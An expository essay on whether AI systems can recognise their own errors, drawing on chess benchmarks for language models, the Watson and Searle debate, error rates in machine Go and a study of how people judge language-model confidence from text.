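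Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google launched in August 2025, has language models play each other. Chessdom reports that in the first chess contest the models received the game as text and had no tools, and that o3 won the exhibition tournament. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table by February 2026. Joshi records that in August 2026 the scores in that table were 1,367 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,258 for Gemini 3 Flash and 623 for GPT-5 mini.

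These scores are useful only for comparing models on the same list. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a different leaderboard that rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869 in April. The *LLM Chess* leaderboard carries a note that ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, so neither figure shows how the model would do against a person with the same rating. In direct play in *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

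Many failures start when a model loses track of the board. ChessBench (2026) gives each model a coherence score based on this kind of error, such as moving a piece through another one. Anyone who knows the rules should score about 1. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.92, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.81 and Claude Fable 5 0.76. Developers have since released stronger models. Models play much better when outside software keeps track of the position.

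### Evaluating the same position twice

Software can detect an illegal move at once, but detecting a bad evaluation normally takes a stronger player. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for one in *Beyond Accuracy* by asking a model to evaluate two positions that must have the same value. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong.

Let $v$ be the correct evaluation and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the model's evaluations of the two positions. Then

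$$|E_1-v|+|E_2-v|\ge|E_1-E_2|,$$

so at least one of the evaluations is off by half the gap or more. If a model scores a position at +0.5 pawns and its equivalent at +4.5, one of the scores is wrong by at least two pawns, whatever the right score is.

Chess offers several ways to make such pairs:

- **Rotation.** Turning the board by 180 degrees leaves the value unchanged if there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and no castling rights.
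- **Mirroring.** Swapping left and right leaves the value unchanged if neither side can still castle.
- **Colour swap.** Exchanging the two sides' pieces and flipping the board reverses the roles of White and Black, so a score of +1 for White should become −1.
- **Rewording.** A description in sentences contains the same information as the compact code that chess programs use.

Hu and colleagues gave six language models 500 pairs of each kind and called a pair consistent if the two scores were within three pawns of each other. The models were most consistent under rewording, with 54% to 97% of pairs consistent, depending on the model. All six did poorly under rotation, where the share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

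The models often misread the rotated boards. The six models together declined to score 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, and in 1,324 of those replies they called a legal position illegal or impossible. In 818 replies, the reason they gave was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. Before rotation, the models had declined to score only 355 of the same positions.

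The rotated positions were unusual, which probably made the results worse. Hu and colleagues took positions from random play and removed all the pawns. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stood on one of the two rows farthest from its starting side. Nearly half of the original positions also had castling rights that the rotated versions lacked, so those pairs were only approximately equivalent. The researchers kept them only if Stockfish gave both versions nearly the same score. Five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Each model scored each position only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be random variation.

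Chess engines can also fail such tests. Hu and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that Stockfish sometimes gave equivalent positions different scores when it searched only ten ply deep. A later team found that it was much more consistent when it searched deeper. Different scores for equivalent positions can therefore be a sign that an engine has not searched for long enough.

A program could run this check before it moves, by scoring the position and its mirror image and searching further if the scores disagree. The check would need no answer key or stronger judge, but it would miss any error that is the same in both versions, such as Stockfish's high score for a fortress. Hu and colleagues found that the models with the most consistent scores, leaving out rotation, were also broadly the most accurate. But a comparison of six models doesn't show that a bad move is more likely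 in positions where a model's scores are inconsistent, and a warning would depend on that.

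## What expert observers say, set against the record

Experts who commented on Watson's 2011 win disagreed about whether it knew anything about itself. Stephen Fleming wrote in Scientific American that Watson relied on "a skill very similar to human self-knowledge", because it rated its confidence in its answers and used the rating to decide whether to buzz. The philosopher John Searle argued in the Wall Street Journal that Watson did not even know it had won. In the passages Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*, Searle argues that a computer only manipulates symbols, and that "Symbols are not meanings".

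Ken Jennings, who lost to Watson, held a view closer to Fleming's. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2015) quotes his impression that his brain did "more or less the same thing" when he decided whether to buzz. Boris Katz, a researcher at MIT, took a position in between. In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), he said that the most important part of Watson's design was its ability to weigh candidate answers against each other, but that blunders such as "Toronto" showed it was incapable of anything like human cognition.

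Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) take an intermediate view of language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They suggest that these models may have an internal mechanism "reflective of self-knowledge", citing evidence that a model's probabilities track its accuracy and that its internal state differs between true and false statements. But they found that users learn little of this from what the model writes.

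### Three separate claims

"The machine knows when it is wrong" can mean three things, each of which can be true without the others: that the system has a usable signal of its errors, that this signal is about the system itself, or that the system understands its situation or experiences doubt.

If a model's confidence reflects only which questions are hard for models in general, it is a usable signal, but it is not information about that particular model. Output consistency does depend on the model's own state, but it gives no warning when the model reliably repeats a wrong answer. Understanding a game does not guarantee that a player will recognise an impending error either. Kasparov understood chess as well as anyone alive when he resigned a game against Deep Blue that he could probably have drawn.

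Fleming and Searle therefore disagree less directly than it seems. Fleming describes a skill, and in the same article he distinguishes an implicit feeling of uncertainty, which people may share with animals, from conscious self-knowledge, which may be unique to humans. He writes that Watson "knew that it knew", and adds that it calculated a rating. Hassabis similarly explained that AlphaGo's "realisation" meant the output of its value network. Kasparov gave no such explanation of Deep Blue's "human sense of danger", and his remark is easy to read as a claim about experience.

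Comparing a system's confidence with its results shows whether the signal is usable. Fleming was right that Watson's was, since Watson got far more of its confident answers right than its doubtful ones. The record can also show whether a signal is about the system itself, if it predicts that system's errors better than other systems' results do. Watson's confidence was about Watson in one sense, since its weights came from Watson's own right and wrong answers. But an engineer with the same data could have calculated the same figure, and nobody seems to have compared it with the results of another quiz program.

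Fleming also wrote that Watson won because it rated its confidence faster than the champions could. This is harder to confirm, because Watson's very fast buzzer would have given it an advantage even if Jennings and Rutter had been sure of their answers sooner.

The evidence that Steyvers and colleagues cite for self-knowledge in language models supports the view that models have a usable signal of when they are likely to be wrong. It does not establish that the signal is specific to each model, because the general difficulty of the questions could produce much of the same pattern.

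### Why Searle's argument survives any score

Searle's article is based on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with Chinese symbols and an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argues that a computer also only follows rules for symbols, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

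The person in the room could calculate Watson's confidence too. The rulebook would give the numbers to look up for each candidate answer, the weights to multiply them by, and a way to turn the total into a percentage. For the Toronto clue, the person would get 14% and write five question marks after the answer. The person would not doubt that Toronto was right, because they would not know the symbols referred to a city, yet their answers, confidence figures and bets would all be the same as Watson's.

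This is why a better score can't refute the argument. Let $U$ be the claim that a system understands and $R$ its record of answers and confidence. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(U\mid R)}{P(\text{not }U\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid U)}{P(R\mid \text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}.$$

If a program would produce the same record with or without understanding, the record is not evidence either way about whether it understands. Searle accepts this in *Minds Brains Programs*, where he says that to someone outside his Chinese room, the answers in Chinese and in English are "equally good".

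By the same reasoning, a bad score can't support Searle. Katz and The New Atlantis (2011) made a different argument, inferring Watson's limits from its blunders. The New Atlantis pointed out that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports knows that the city is not in the United States. Evidence can weaken this kind of argument, because if blunders count against human-like cognition, there is less evidence against a system that makes fewer of them. Darwinian Conservatism points out that human contestants get confused too.

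Searle's critics mostly reject his premise about what understanding is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, as one of the argument's main targets. Watson's low confidence played part of the role of doubt, since weak evidence caused it and it made Watson stay silent or buzz more slowly. It did not trigger a check of why the evidence was weak or whether Toronto fitted the category. A functionalist would therefore consider experiments on what a confidence signal does relevant to whether a machine doubts, while Searle would not.

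Another reply is that we should not look for understanding in the person. The encyclopedia traces this question to a "paper machine" that Alan Turing described in 1948, a set of written instructions for playing chess. Someone who has never heard of chess could follow them and produce good moves. It is unclear whether anyone in that case is playing chess, or whether the person, the instructions and the paper are playing it together.

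The encyclopedia also notes that Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, which the 1980 argument does not directly support. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. On that view, a machine might understand that its answer is doubtful without feeling anything.

### Two claims that are too strong

Leaving experience aside, the claim that machines cannot tell when they are about to err is testable and false. Watson's estimate of its chances on "U.S. Cities" was low before it received the clue. On move 37, Deep Blue kept searching as the score of its preferred move fell, and then found a better move. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained could usually predict from a trivia question alone whether they would answer it correctly.

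The record also counts against the claim that machines know when they are about to err. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still high when it made its decisive mistake against Lee Sedol. KataGo's stayed close to 100% while an adversary surrounded its stones, and Stockfish scored a position as winning when it could not break its opponent's fortress. In Regent Chess, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's high-confidence captures were nearly all wrong.

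A few cases can refute a claim that allows no exceptions, but they can't show how often a warning precedes an error. That requires knowing how often the programs err.

### Error rates in machine Go

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), compared 200 professional games played since 2016 with 200 games from open computer tournaments. They used KataGo, at 1,000 visits per position, to evaluate the first 200 moves of each game. They counted a move as an error if it was more than three points worse than KataGo's best move.

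| Moves counted | Programs' error rate | Professionals' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All moves | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Contested positions only | 2.1% | 4.4% |

The programs made four times as many errors as the professionals on the raw figures, for two main reasons. Many programs give up points for safety once they are far ahead, as AlphaGo did. Programs also tend to play on when they are hopelessly behind, and lose more stones in desperate invasions, whereas professionals resign. Many of the computer games were mismatches, and the median final lead was 70.5 points, compared with 12.4 in the professional games.

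Few of these moves are errors in the strict sense of changing who would win under perfect play. Cerioli and colleagues therefore kept only the moves up to the point where KataGo's estimate first left the range from 10% to 90%.

Counting only the moves made while a game is still contested can greatly change the error rate. Suppose two programs make one error in 50 contested moves, then play 150 more moves with 41 errors. Their error rate is 21% over the whole game (42 in 200) but 2% over the contested moves (1 in 50). The professionals' rate barely changed because their games usually stayed close for longer and ended in resignation.

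The 2.1% figure comes from tournament entrants that ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so it is not an error rate for the strongest programs. KataGo's assessments may also be biased. It was not among the programs tested, but it may overrate moves by programs of similar design, and it will miss any error that it would make itself.

The contested moves also came at different stages of the game. The programs' games left the contested range much earlier, so more of their contested moves came from the opening, where professionals also make almost no errors. The professionals' error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near the end. The programs' rate stayed low throughout, but few of their games were still contested that late. The study gives good reason to reject the raw comparison, but the averages may overstate the programs' advantage.

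It is hard to build a useful alarm for errors this rare, because even if it went off on only a tenth of good moves, most of its warnings would be false.

KataGo itself probably makes large errors less often. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in a 2026 interview that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play over a whole game. If so, it makes at most four errors of more than three points per game. Morse thinks most of its errors lose far fewer points, often a fraction of a point. His figures are estimates, because nobody has a perfect player to test KataGo against outside solved endgames such as Husna and Müller's.

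### Which errors people remember

A game record contains only the moves a program played, so it omits mistakes that a longer search prevented. This makes the program's warnings look less effective than they are.

Suppose a program is about to make 100 mistakes over many games. Its score falls in time to warn of 80 of them, and a longer search corrects 70 of those. Of the 30 mistakes it still plays, only 10 followed a falling score. Someone who studies only the played mistakes will conclude that the warning works a third of the time, although it works 80% of the time. This underestimate grows as the program corrects more of the mistakes it is warned about.

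Deep Blue's 37th move is an exception, because accounts of its search survive. We know only from those accounts that the program initially rated the queen move highest. Its developers did not report how many mistakes the extra search prevented in total.

Other omissions make the programs look better than they are. Spectators soon forget a false alarm, in which a long search changes nothing, and they may not notice a mistake that the opponent fails to punish. The adversarial attacks on KataGo have the opposite bias, since researchers trained a program to find positions where KataGo fails. A 97% success rate for such an attack is weak evidence of how often KataGo's confidence is wrong in ordinary games.

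People also remember errors they can understand. Morse says that the weakness involving rings of stones became famous because it was easy for humans to grasp, and that KataGo probably has many others that are harder to grasp. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) argues that memorable failures are valuable to human players. Chess beginners learn Fool's Mate, a checkmate within the first few moves, and the shock teaches them to watch distant pieces. But memorable failures are a poor sample for estimating how often errors happen.

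Watson's best-known mistake was answering "Toronto". The audience gasped, according to The New Atlantis, and Katz cited the answer as proof of Watson's limits. But Watson's low confidence correctly indicated that the answer was likely to be wrong, and the mistake cost it little. Its wrong answer to the clue about a period of art is much less famous, although Watson was confident enough to buzz.

Observers may also see a mistake where there is none. Morse was studying a game KataGo had played against itself and thought KataGo had overlooked a clever tactic about 50 moves ahead. The search data indicated that KataGo had found the tactic and played into it anyway, because every alternative also seemed to lose and this line was the most complicated. An observer with only the moves would have recorded a blunder that KataGo gave no warning of.

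### Judging a model by the way it writes

Users of a language model usually see neither its probabilities nor its search data, so they have to judge its confidence from its text. In a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence, Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. Steyvers described the problem to UC Irvine (2025) as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

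The study had 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, then had it explain its answer. In the first experiment, participants read each question and the model's explanation and estimated the chance the answer was right.

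| Model | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was a fairly good signal. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked ones on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to chatbots doing better than that would have expected too much. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at spotting wrong answers. A more likely reason is that the models wrote each explanation to support an answer they had already chosen, so the wrong answers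 came with arguments too.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence, and varied the length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34.

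Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though a gap remained. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, and newer models may write differently, but it suggests that part of the problem is that models' wording does not convey their confidence.

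However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

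Morse sees something similar among Go players. He told Lantz that weaker players have become far too confident in the moves KataGo recommends, and the program comes with no warning against this. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, sometimes says in his own game commentaries that he believes a KataGo recommendation is a mistake.
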